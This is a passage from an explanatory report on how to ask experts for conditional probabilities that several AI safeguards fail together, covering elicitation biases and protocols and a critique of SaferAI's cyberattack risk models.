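(1 − d) × p + d × (1 − p) = d + (1 − 2d) × p

With d at 0.1, people would on average estimate a true 1% as 10.8%, a true 50% as 50%, and a true 99% as 89.2%. This would look like conservatism. In Burns and Pearl's experiment, the average estimate was closer to 50% than the true proportion was in 65% of cases, which fits the theory.

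Noise can also make someone rate a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts, if the two have similar true probabilities. But if both estimates are equally noisy, this should happen less than half the time. The theory can explain results like those of the Linda problem, where 85% of people rated the conjunction as more probable, only if judgements of conjunctions are noisier than judgements of their parts.

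The theory's best evidence comes from a sum of four probabilities. For any two events, the rules of probability require that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

If all four answers contain the same amount of noise, their biases cancel, so the sum should still average zero. Experiments have confirmed this prediction, which would be surprising if people ignored the rules of probability altogether.

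If noise affects conditional probabilities in the same way, it would make a chain of reliable safeguards look much weaker than it is. Suppose the true probabilities are 1%, 5% and 20%, so all three safeguards fail together once in 10,000 requests. With d at 0.1, the average answers would be 10.8%, 14% and 26%, and their product would be about 0.4%, or 39 times too high. Asking more experts would not help, because the bias is in the average answer. In the rare-language example, the errors nearly cancel, and the product is 0.152 instead of the correct 0.147.

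### Judging dependence itself

Moskowitz and Sarin (1983), in *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making*, found that the conditional probabilities people gave were often inconsistent with one another. Consistency depended partly on whether the question went from cause to effect or the reverse, and on whether one event made the other more or less likely.

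It improved significantly when people used a joint probability table, which has a cell for each combination of events. The expert described earlier, who thinks refusal training fails on 20% of requests and the filter on 2%, but gives 50% for P(F2 | F1), would have to fill in the table like this:

| | Filter fails | Filter works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training fails | 10% | 10% | 20% |
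| Refusal training works | −8% | 88% | 80% |
| Total | 2% | 98% | 100% |

The negative number shows that at least one of the expert's three answers is wrong. If the table had no negative numbers, the answers would be possible but could still be wrong.

Moskowitz and Sarin also argue that experts need only judge events singly and in pairs, because those answers largely determine the probabilities that depend on two or more earlier events. That is partly true in the rare-language example. Each safeguard fails on 26% of requests and each pair fails together on 17%. All three must therefore fail together on between 8% and 17% of requests, which puts human review's conditional failure probability between 0.47 and 1. With more reliable safeguards, the answers about pairs may not narrow the range at all. If each safeguard fails on 1% of requests and each pair on 0.1%, the third safeguard's conditional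 failure probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so experts would have to judge it directly.

*Assessing Dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of asking people how strongly two variables are related. These included asking for the correlation itself, for a conditional probability, and for the probability that the taller of two people is also the heavier. Asking for the correlation gave the most accurate answers. People also found it easier than the other methods, their answers varied less, and it avoided the mathematical contradictions that some other methods produced. Familiarity with the variables and training both helped somewhat, and averaging one person's answers from several methods could also improve accuracy.

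It is less clear that asking experts for a correlation would work when failures are rare. If refusal training fails on 10% of requests and the filter on 1%, the correlation between their failures cannot exceed 0.30, even if the filter fails only on requests where refusal training has also failed. An expert used to correlations between quantities such as height and weight might say 0.5, which is impossible here. Even a correlation of 0.1, which looks negligible, would mean that the filter fails on 4% of the requests that get past refusal training, four times its overall rate.

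### Does splitting the question help?

In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer used a theoretical model of the random error in people's answers to calculate how much error remains after an analyst combines the answers to several smaller questions. Splitting a question up this way may reduce or increase the error, depending on the smaller questions.

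Suppose an expert judges a filter's failure probability separately for two equally common kinds of request, and the analyst averages the answers. If the errors are independent and equally large, averaging halves their variance. But the expert also has to judge how common each kind is, and an error in that judgement matters more the further apart the two failure probabilities are. If that judgement and a direct answer are both as noisy as the separate answers, the total variance is about 46% lower than for the direct answer when the failure probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, but about 14% higher when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

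When estimates in a chain are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. If each of three estimates is typically wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3. If all three are too low by a factor of two, the product is too low by a factor of eight. Under-updating causes errors that all go in the same direction, because it lowers every conditional probability after the first. Decomposition would still be worthwhile if experts' direct estimates of the joint probability were wrong by a factor of 100.

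Several experiments support breaking a probability judgment into parts. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by estimating conditional probabilities involving a related event. The second method was more accurate and gave more consistent results when the students repeated the questionnaire. Combining the conditional probabilities seemed to reduce both random errors and overly extreme answers.

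MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed two earlier studies and found that decomposing a question into parts improved accuracy on nine problems whose answers were extreme and uncertain, but not on six others. Burns and Pearl describe an early test of this method, in which people estimated quantities such as the pounds of tobacco the United States processed in 1972. Decomposition helped most when people knew almost nothing about the answer.

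Other experiments found no benefit from decomposition. Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) came closer to the problem of a chain in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, where they asked 36 people to forecast real combinations of events. Forecasts calculated from these people's ordinary and conditional probabilities were no better than their direct forecasts. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, also found that decomposition did not improve the accuracy or calibration of people's probability distributions. In Burns and Pearl's experiment, nine comparisons showed a significant difference; calculated estimates did better in five and direct estimates in four.

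Decomposition may not help experts estimate how often several good safeguards fail together, even though this quantity is extreme and uncertain, like those in the problems where decomposition helped. Someone who has no idea how much tobacco the country processed may still know its population and roughly how many people smoked. But an expert who can't say how often three safeguards fail together may know just as little about how often the third fails after the first two. Burns and Pearl quote critics of decomposition who make a similar point, that the smaller questions can be psychologically harder than the original.

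Wright and colleagues also found that people whose judgments followed the rules of probability more closely were not much more accurate. Making an expert's answers consistent with one another may therefore do little to make them correct.

### Missing branches

Decomposition can also mislead if the analyst leaves something out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in the 1970s in a study called *Fault trees*. They showed people a fault tree, a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, whose last branch was "all other problems". They then asked what share of failures each branch accounted for.

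People who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures in the last branch, "all other problems", and a combined 39% in the starting system, ignition and vandalism branches. Another group saw a tree without those three branches, so they should have put about 47% in "all other problems", but they put 14% there. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing. People gave a branch more weight when the tree split it into two, but adding detail had only small effects.

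An expert who judges a safeguard from a list of ways it could fail would probably underestimate the chance that it fails in a way not on the list. A request could also bypass the listed safeguards, as happened when Anthropic's classifiers did not cover its human-feedback platforms. If the event tree has no branch for such a bypass, the experts may not notice the omission, even if they judge the other branches carefully.

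### Too high or too low?

The table shows how each error would affect an estimate of joint failure.

| Error | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Looking only for a way one failure could cause the next | Too low |
| Giving earlier failures too little weight as evidence | Too low |
| Forgetting causes of failure that are not listed | Too low |
| Underestimating the combined chance of many attempts or many unlikely causes | Too low |
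| Ignoring how rare a hidden condition is | Too high |
| Judging the whole conjunction at once | Too high |
| Noise, when the true probabilities are small | Too high |
| Confusing P(F2 given F1) with P(F1 given F2) | Too high if the later safeguard is more reliable, too low if it is less reliable |

How the analyst asks the question probably affects which errors dominate. People asked about the whole chain are prone to overestimate the probability that every safeguard fails, while people asked about each step in turn have several chances to revise their estimates too little after earlier failures. Psychologists measured these errors in different tasks, so the results can't be added up to estimate how far wrong an expert on safeguards would be.

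Most of the evidence comes from students. The main exceptions are the internists, the forecasters, the mechanics and the medical professionals who neglected alternative causes. Knowing the subject didn't help much, since the internists committed the conjunction fallacy about as often as the students did. Statistical training helped in one version of the Linda problem, which made the relationship between the two statements obvious. Only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses committed the fallacy on that version. When the relationship was less obvious, doctoral students with advanced training did almost as badly as beginners.

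No one in these experiments judged whether a safeguard would fail after earlier ones had failed. Werner (2018), in *Structured Expert Judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling of uncertainty*, did ask specialists about real dependent risks, including terrorist attacks in different regions and bacteria resistant to more than one antibiotic. But Werner was demonstrating new ways to ask for such judgments, and the resistance rates were for 2021, three years after the thesis, so it could not show how accurate the specialists were.

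## How should the question be put to experts?

An analyst can ask experts for a conditional failure probability in several ways, and experiments with students don't settle which is best for AI safeguards. Engineers and insurers have more practical experience of asking experts about linked failures, and much of their advice is about what to do before asking for a number.

### Describe one failure that everyone can picture

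The analyst has to specify who is sending the requests, what they want, which version of the system they face and what counts as a failure. If the analyst asks only how likely the filter is to fail once refusal training has failed, one expert may imagine a teenager who got lucky with a crude request, and another a skilled team that spent weeks on a jailbreak. Their answers could then differ by a factor of ten without any real disagreement. The analyst should also state that refusal training was running and failed, because an expert who imagines it switched off will give the filter's ordinary probability of failure.

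*Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) repeats advice from the statisticians Joseph Kadane and Lara Wolfson, who recommend asking only about things someone could observe, asking for judgements both with and without the condition, and frequently telling experts what their answers imply. Under the first recommendation, experts could be asked whether a filter will block a particular harmful answer, but not about the "strength of the link" between two safeguards, which no one can observe.

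Small words can also mislead. Werner notes that some people hear "and" as "and then", so they give a conditional probability when the analyst wants a joint one. "If" and "given that" can suggest that the first event causes the second. Counting requests avoids most of these problems:

"Suppose people using published jailbreaks send the current chatbot 10,000 requests for help growing a dangerous virus. Despite its refusal training, the chatbot writes harmful answers to 1,000 of them. How many of those 1,000 answers would the output filter let through?"

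Experts may find it hard to take an unlikely condition seriously. The US Bureau of Reclamation's *Event Trees*, guidance for engineers who assess dams and levees, gives the example of water washing soil out of an embankment from the inside. The tree divides this failure into steps: the embankment has a flaw, erosion starts there, the erosion continues, and so on until the dam breaches. An expert judging whether erosion would continue has to assume that the flaw exists and erosion has started, even if both are very unlikely. Engineers find this hard to remember, so the analyst should restate the whole condition at every step.

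### Settle the ordinary probabilities

Experts need an ordinary failure probability for each safeguard before they judge the conditional ones. If test data exist for the right kind of request, the analyst can give everyone the same figures. Otherwise the experts have to estimate them. Werner warns that if nobody specifies these probabilities, each expert will assume different ones and their conditional answers won't be comparable. Some experts may refuse to answer because they think the process is flawed.

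Asking experts for everything in one session tires them, but a second session is harder to arrange. With only three safeguards, one session is probably manageable if most of the ordinary probabilities come from test results.

### Ask how the earlier safeguard failed

Before giving a number, each expert should explain how refusal training came to fail. An expert who hasn't thought about the cause has little reason to move far from the ordinary probability.

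Werner developed a procedure for this step, in which a facilitator works with one expert at a time. The expert first lists reasons why the first bad outcome might happen. The expert then sorts these into trigger events, such as a new jailbreak spreading online, and enabling conditions, such as users being free to make many attempts, and draws links between them. Next, the facilitator copies only the triggers onto a blank page for the second outcome, and the expert works out what would follow from them. The expert gives a probability only after this step. At the end, the experts see one another's anonymized diagrams and may change their answers.

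Werner tried this with five people who managed master's courses at a British university. They judged whether a new data science course would earn little in fees if an established business course did. One expert, whose diagrams took about an hour, thought most events that pushed the business course's income below its median would affect the other course in a broadly similar way. For income in the worst 5% of outcomes, the expert thought events would affect both courses equally, because such a large fall would have to come from something affecting universities in general. Most of the others reasoned the same way, and nobody changed their answer after seeing the other diagrams. The forecasts were for 2020/21, after the thesis was finished, so Werner could not check whether the diagrams made them more accurate.

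The reasoning about extreme outcomes probably applies to safeguards too. Refusal training may fail on one request because of an odd choice of words, but if it fails on most requests for a week, the cause is more likely to be something that also affects the filter. The analyst should therefore ask about these two conditions separately.

One vivid story can dominate an expert's thinking, so Werner recommends asking for alternative scenarios and choosing experts with different backgrounds. The list of causes should also include "something else", since people tend to forget causes that aren't listed.

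Wilkerson and Smith (2018), in *Customised Structural Elicitation*, also argue for agreeing on the structure of a problem before asking for probabilities, partly because asking for them takes so much time. They want the structure to match the way experts naturally describe the process. If human reviewers think about accounts rather than single requests, for example, it may be better to ask about 1,000 accounts at every step than to make the reviewers convert their estimates to requests.

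### Choose a format

The table compares six ways of asking how one failure relates to another. The rankings come from the experiments by Clemen and colleagues, as Werner reports them.

| Format | What the expert has to do | What is known of its performance |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | Think only of occasions when the earlier safeguards failed | Fourth of six for accuracy and among the worst for coherence |
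| Count of requests | The same, but with numbers of requests | Counts make single quantities easier to judge and reduce the conjunction fallacy |
| Joint probability | Judge how often everything fails, among all occasions | Least accurate of the six, and often mathematically impossible |
| Correlation | Know what a given correlation would mean for these events | Most accurate of the six, on familiar subjects such as height and weight |
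| Level of dependence | Choose from a list such as "low", "moderate" and "high" | A seven-point verbal scale did well on accuracy and coherence |
| Hidden condition | Name a shared cause and judge how each safeguard performs with and without it | Actuaries found one version easy, which says little about its accuracy |

Conditional probabilities did poorly in that comparison, but the result was less clear when 14 experts judged how air pollution in Alabama was related to emissions. The three most accurate experts gave correlations, but the experts who gave conditional probabilities did better on average. The two groups worked with different versions of the model, so the study doesn't establish which format was better.

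Asking experts for correlations seems a poor choice for safeguards, despite the method's good record. Weather forecasters learn to judge correlations well because they get frequent feedback, but experts on AI safeguards get almost none. Also, if two safeguards have different failure rates, the correlation between their failures can't reach 1.

A list of dependence levels is easier to use, but somebody still has to convert the levels into numbers. The conversion in THERP, the nuclear method for human error, can give impossible results. Suppose refusal training fails on 5% of all requests and the filter fails on 1%. "High" dependence then implies that the filter fails 50.5% of the time when refusal training does, so it would fail on at least 2.5% of all requests, which contradicts the 1%.

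Counts of requests are probably the best main format. They give the number needed for the chain rule, and experts on extreme rainfall in the Netherlands have answered a similarly worded question. Werner describes how those experts considered all the periods in Rotterdam when rain lasted more than four hours, and judged in what percentage more than 6 mm fell. However, the condition gets longer with each safeguard, and Werner reports that experts become more uneasy as it does.

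The hidden-condition format avoids long conditions, so it is a useful second method. In the version for actuaries, experts list the causes that could make one loss extremely large. They judge how likely each cause is to be present when that loss occurs, and how likely the cause is to make a second loss extremely large. For safeguards the calculation is

P(F2 | F1) = P(cause 1 | F1) × P(F2 | cause 1) + P(cause 2 | F1) × P(F2 | cause 2) + …

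In the rare-language example, 69% of refusal failures involve the language, so the formula gives 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1, or 0.65. The second term covers requests without the language, and leaving it out would make the answer slightly too low. The causes must not overlap, or the formula will count some failures twice. The formula also assumes that once the cause is known, the first failure gives no more information about the second. If experts can think of another link between the safeguards, they need to add it as a cause.

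### Check the answer against its ceiling

The filter and refusal training can't both fail more often than the filter fails. Dividing both of those probabilities by P(F1) gives a limit on the conditional probability:

P(F2 | F1) ≤ P(F2) / P(F1)

Suppose refusal training fails on 5% of requests and the filter fails on 1%. The filter can then fail on at most 0.01 / 0.05, or 20%, of the requests that get past refusal training. An expert who answers 50% has contradicted one of the two failure rates. Out of 10,000 requests, 500 would get past refusal training and the filter would miss 250 of those, but a 1% failure rate means it misses only 100 of all 10,000.

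The analyst should not simply lower the answer to 20%. That would mean every request the filter misses also gets past refusal training, which few experts would believe of two separate safeguards. It is better to find out where the contradiction came from. There are several likely explanations:

- The expert answered the reverse question. If half of the 100 requests the filter misses also get past refusal training, both safeguards fail on 50 requests, and the conditional probability is 50 out of 500, or 10%.
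- The expert was thinking of skilled attackers, while the 5% and 1% came from ordinary test requests. All the probabilities then need estimating again for skilled attackers.
- The expert doesn't believe the test results. An answer of 50% is possible if the filter really fails on at least 2.5% of requests, or if refusal training fails on no more than 2%.

Telling experts the ceiling in advance would prevent such contradictions, but Werner warns that fixed limits can make a question much less intuitive. Telling them in advance could also hide an expert's misunderstanding. Asking first and showing the ceiling afterwards seems better. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Subjective Probability* (2019), training material for dam engineers, has a section on coherence checks.

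An answer below the ceiling can still have odd implications, so it helps to show the expert how often the filter would fail when refusal training works. An answer of 15%, for example, means that both safeguards fail on 75 requests and that the filter misses only 25 of the other 9,500, or about 0.3%. The expert may find that too low and revise the answer.

For the third safeguard, human review, the corresponding ceiling is P(F3) / P(F1 and F2). Two good safeguards rarely fail together, so this ceiling is often above 100% and rules out nothing. If the experts have also judged how often human review fails together with each earlier safeguard, the analyst can replace P(F3) with the smaller of those two probabilities, which may give a useful ceiling.

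Some experts will not give exact numbers. *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (Druzdzel, 2013) proposes treating whatever they will say as a constraint on the possible joint probabilities. In the same example, an expert might say only that the filter is at least twice as likely as usual to fail once refusal training has failed. The filter's conditional probability of failure is then at least 2%, so both safeguards fail on 0.1% to 1% of requests. That range may be narrow enough for some decisions.

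### Change the order of the chain

The probability that all the safeguards fail is the same whatever order the experts consider them in. For two safeguards,

P(F1) × P(F2 | F1) = P(F2) × P(F1 | F2)

If an expert thinks refusal training has a 5% chance of failing and the filter has a 1% chance, and gives the filter a 10% chance of failing once refusal training has failed, the expert should give refusal training a 50% chance of failing once the filter has failed. The Bureau of Reclamation likewise allows event trees that don't follow chronological order.

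If there are several experts, the analyst can ask half of them in the usual order and half in reverse. If the two groups' joint probabilities differ consistently, the order is influencing the answers. The reverse order is less natural because experts must predict how human reviewers would judge harmful answers that the model never wrote, so it is more useful as a check than as the main question.

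The Bureau warns against letting the estimated risk depend on how many branches an analyst has drawn. A simple test is to merge two steps, ask experts about them as a single step, and compare the answer with the product of the separate answers.

### One expert's estimate from start to finish

Suppose an analyst is estimating how often all three of the chatbot's safeguards would fail on 10,000 requests for help growing a dangerous virus. The analyst already has the ordinary probabilities: refusal training fails on 1,000 of the requests, the filter would miss 500, and human review would miss 2,000.

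The analyst first asks how refusal training would fail. The expert thinks it would fail mainly when users split a request into innocent-looking steps, and expects this to make the filter and the reviewers more likely to fail too.

The analyst then asks how many of the 1,000 requests that get past refusal training would also get past the filter. The expert says 150. This is below the ceiling of 500, and it implies that the filter would miss 350 of the other 9,000 requests, which the expert finds reasonable. The analyst next asks how many of those 150 would get past human review, and the expert says 45. The first estimate of the joint failure probability is therefore 45 in 10,000, or 0.45%.

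Next, the analyst uses the hidden-condition format. The expert thinks users would split 1,000 of the 10,000 requests into steps, and that refusal training would fail on 500 of these, the filter on 300 and human review on 600. The analyst subtracts these failures from the totals to get the failures on other requests, so the expert doesn't have to estimate them. The last two rows assume that the safeguards fail independently among requests of the same kind.

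| | Split requests | Other requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Refusal training fails | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Filter fails | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Human review fails | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Refusal training and filter fail | 150 | 11 | 161 |
| All three fail | 90 | 2 | 92 |

The second estimate is 92 in 10,000, about twice the first. Most of the difference comes from human review, which fails on 30% of the requests that reach it according to the direct answers and 57% according to the table. The figures for the filter are close, with 150 requests missed according to the direct answers and 161 according to the table.

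The analyst points out that 150 of the 161 requests that reach the reviewers are split ones, and that the expert expected reviewers to miss 60% of those. The expert agrees that 30% was too low but thinks 57% is slightly too high, since users who get this far will often have made earlier attempts that reviewers can see. The expert settles on 50%. The final estimate is

0.10 × 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.0075

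or 75 in 10,000. Multiplying the ordinary probabilities would have given 10 in 10,000. The analyst records the original answers and the reason for the change along with the final figure, so that others can judge whether the expert was persuaded by a good argument or merely by the table.

### Use a protocol for several experts

Three established protocols differ mainly in how they combine experts' answers. They were developed largely for estimating single quantities, so each needs some adjustment for a chain of safeguards.

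In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts answer privately, see one another's answers, discuss them, and then answer privately again. The analyst averages the second answers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses this protocol for AI. For a chain of safeguards, the discussion should cover how the earlier ones failed, since experts may give different conditional probabilities only because they imagined different failures.

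SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also begins with private judgements, but the group then agrees on one probability distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. When two quantities are dependent, the group can agree on a distribution for the first, then on distributions for the second at several assumed values of the first. This produces a single chain of distributions, so there is nothing to average. But one confident person may sway the group at every step.

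Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the analyst already knows. Some of those questions need to be about dependence. Werner reports that in the Dutch rainfall study, the experts who were best at judging single quantities were not necessarily the best at judging how quantities were related.

IDEA seems the most practical of the three for AI safeguards, because good test questions about joint failures are scarce and its second private round limits the influence of a dominant expert. Analysts should say how they combined the answers, whichever protocol they choose. Werner found 53 published case studies in which analysts asked experts about dependence, and in 37% of them the analysts didn't explain how they combined the answers.

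### Combine whole chains

When several experts have judged the same chain, the analyst should calculate each expert's joint probability and then average those probabilities. Averaging the experts' answers at each step and multiplying the averages can give a result that no expert believes.

Suppose Expert A thinks refusal training fails on only 5% of requests, but these are so difficult that the filter then fails on 60% of them. Expert B thinks refusal training fails on 30% of requests, many of them easy, and that the filter then fails on only 10% of them. Both experts therefore think the two safeguards fail together on 3% of requests. Averaging their estimates for each step gives 17.5% and 35%, and multiplying those averages gives 6.1%, about twice what both experts believe.

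The error can also go the other way. Suppose Expert C thinks each of three safeguards fails 10% of the time, even after the earlier ones have failed, and Expert D thinks each fails 50% of the time.

| | Refusal training fails | Filter then fails | Review then fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expert D | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Average of each step, multiplied | 30% | 30% | 30% | 2.7% |
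| Average of whole chains | 30% | 43% | 48% | 6.3% |

The last row is correct if C and D deserve equal weight. Its conditional probabilities rise along the chain because each failure is evidence that D is right. The analyst can get the 43% by averaging the experts' probabilities that the first two safeguards both fail (1% and 25%), then dividing by their average probability that the first fails (30%).

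Statisticians have objected to this kind of averaging because it can create dependence where every expert believes there is none, as it does with C and D. Werner thinks the objection matters less if the experts have also described the structure of the problem. The dependence is also reasonable here, since C and D disagree about something that affects all three safeguards, perhaps the attackers' skill.

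The same mistake can occur in a computer simulation. If the program picks an expert at random for each step, the results will average 2.7%. It should pick one expert at the start of each run and use that person's answers for the whole chain.

When an analyst averages whole chains, the highest estimate can dominate the result. Nearly all of the 6.3% comes from Expert D. A geometric average, which multiplies the two joint probabilities and takes the square root, would give 1.1%. The analyst should choose between these averages before seeing the answers and publish each expert's chain alongside the result, so that readers can see how much the result depends on one person.

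## How have experts been asked about chains of steps in AI risk?

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), one of the first attempts to ask experts about a whole chain of steps in AI risk. The paper models nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates how much damage each does in a year and how much AI adds to it. The same arithmetic applies to safeguards, because an attack succeeds only if all its steps succeed, and each successful step means that a defence has failed.

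### Nine models of cyberattacks

The scenarios are phishing by amateurs, theft of company data, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that overload a website, ransomware against small companies and against large ones, sabotage of small infrastructure facilities and of large ones, and espionage by the most capable states. In each, the expected annual damage is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

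The probability of success is itself a product. Its factors come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, gaining administrator rights and spreading from one machine to others. A model includes a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack.

SaferAI's researchers first used incident reports and industry statistics to estimate each factor for attackers without useful AI, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. They also tested whether a reviewer would approve whatever they sent, by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they gave one reviewer, along with the supporting reasons. Murray and colleagues report in their methodology paper that the reviewer objected to all three.

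The researchers then asked experts how the factors would change if attackers had AI of a given ability. They measured ability with two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. In a typical question, they named one task as the hardest the AI could solve and asked how likely a criminal group with that AI would be to develop a certain kind of malware.

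Human experts answered these questions for only one scenario, ransomware against a small company. Nine of the 43 people SaferAI approached took part. The model has ten factors and the researchers chose five levels of ability, so a full set of answers required 50 best guesses. Each guess needed a lowest and highest plausible value, a level of confidence in that range, and reasons. To save work, the researchers didn't ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) led the discussion. The exercise took about eight weeks and cost $10,000.

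A computer simulation then combined the answers. In each run, it picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. Using the same expert throughout a run avoided the mistake that would have changed 6.3% to 2.7% for Experts C and D.

### What the experts and their AI stand-ins answered

Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as people might if they knew their view was unusual. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, and averaged 0.38, so some experts were about as sure of their unusual answers as of their ordinary ones. The correlations don't show who was right, since the whole group could be wrong.

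The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. As the hypothetical AI became more capable, they disagreed more about quantities but about the same amount about probabilities. That may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Some experts also made mistakes. One estimated that there would be a third as many attackers with AI as in the baseline without it, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

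For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the human experts with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented cybersecurity specialists. When the researchers compared the model with the human experts on the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. It also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, even though the researchers had told it that the more capable AI could do everything the weaker one could.

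Small differences compound over a long chain. If the probabilities of seven steps were each 6% too low, their product would be 35% too low. Errors in the quantities can matter far more. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in places more than ten times the AI's. Agreement on the individual probabilities is therefore weak support for using the AI's totals, and would be even if the human answers were known to be accurate.

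In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the risk fell. Part of the fall came from the AI stand-ins' reasoning that current tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. Another part is an artefact of the stand-ins replacing some wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. This lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same, because a few very high values greatly raise the average of a lopsided range. Murray and colleagues advise against using any of the exact numbers for decisions.

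### Conditioning only on the previous step

The chain rule conditions each step on all the earlier ones, but SaferAI asked experts to condition only on the previous step and the AI's ability. Murray and colleagues say that analysts can multiply these answers because an attack fails if any step fails. That lets analysts ignore every path with a failed step, but multiplying also requires that, once the expert knows a step succeeded, the steps before it give no further information about the next one. In the rare-language example, the earlier steps did give further information, which is why the same shortcut gave 0.111 instead of 0.147.

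The experts may have corrected this themselves. An expert who is told that an attacker has gained administrator rights in a company's network will probably assume that the attacker first got into the network, and so condition on the whole path. The methodology paper also describes the estimates as conditional on the success of "previous steps", in the plural. But an expert can assume the earlier steps succeeded without treating those successes as evidence that the attacker is skilled or the company careless. Asking about the whole path would have added only a few words to each question.

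Conditioning on the AI's ability removes part of the dependence between steps. If steps tended to succeed together only because some attackers had better AI, they would be independent once the expert knew which AI the attackers had. The scenario also fixes the attackers' general level of skill and the type of target. It doesn't fix how well a particular company defends itself, and a company that is slow to install security updates probably also has poor monitoring.

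Suppose half of all small companies are careless and half are careful. An attack has ten steps, each of which succeeds 60% of the time against a careless company and 20% of the time against a careful one. Among companies of the same kind, the steps succeed or fail independently of each other.

| Calculation | Probability that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Each step's ordinary probability (40%) | 0.01% |
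| Each step given the previous one (40%, then 50% every time) | 0.08% |
| Each step given all the earlier ones | 0.30% |

Conditioning on the previous step corrects some of the error, but the result is still too low by a factor of about four. SaferAI mainly reports the factor by which AI increases the risk, and that figure may be much more accurate. If AI raised the success rates in this example to 70% and 30%, the true risk would rise by a factor of 4.7, and conditioning on the previous step would give 4.8. This method understates the risk with and without AI by nearly the same proportion, so most of the error cancels. The error would not cancel in an estimate of the damage in dollars, which a regulator would need to set a limit.

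### Dependence the models leave out

Factors other than the steps can also be linked. For example, the number of attempts should rise with the probability of success, because more criminals will try an attack that usually works. Suppose there is an even chance of either 100 attempts a year that succeed 1% of the time or 300 that succeed 5% of the time. The expected number of successes is 8 a year, but multiplying the average number of attempts (200) by the average success rate (3%) gives 6. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models omit this link.

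They could have included it with a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions and sets how strongly they move together, without changing any of them. They decided against copulas for simplicity. SaferAI's researchers have also argued that experts would have to estimate additional numbers for a copula, and that the harm from bad estimates might outweigh the benefit. This would be a real burden on the experts, who already had up to 50 questions to answer. But omitting the link amounts to estimating it at zero, which is implausible for attackers who want to make money. In the rare-language example, an expert who revised too little still came much closer than one who assumed independence. A cautious guess about the strength of this link would probably also be better than omitting it.

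The models also don't account for unforeseen ways of succeeding, and they treat attackers as having full use of the AI, as if its safeguards always failed. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets past those safeguards, which they left out because even leading AI models were still easy to jailbreak. Adding that factor would raise the problem of dependence again, because criminals who can get past an AI's safeguards are probably better hackers than most. The analyst should therefore multiply by their success rate, which is likely to be higher than the average for the whole group.

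### Narrow questions or one total?

In an online discussion of the models, a critic argued for describing the AI to cybersecurity experts and asking them directly to estimate the annual damage. Experts who estimate a total can account for things the models hold fixed. A very profitable attack will attract many more attackers. Companies that lose too much money will improve their defences, the easiest targets will run out, and governments may intervene. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software. The critic thought that any of these might change the total greatly, and that accounting for them mattered more than getting the individual steps right.

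One of the modellers replied that the experts in SaferAI's workshops had found narrow questions easier to think about and easier to agree on as a group. Narrow answers also show where the risk comes from. In the ransomware scenario, attackers without AI fail more often at gaining administrator rights than at spreading through the network, while attackers with the AI of late 2025 fail more often at spreading. A company could use that result to decide which defences to strengthen.

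The critic didn't think agreement among experts favoured narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and a model chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. The modeller answered that experts asked for a total may disagree only because they are imagining different attacks. However, in SaferAI's methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe the same problem as a weakness of narrow questions. They warn that experts may each imagine a different way of carrying out a step, so that their combined answers don't describe a coherent attack, and say that asking about the overall outcome avoids this.

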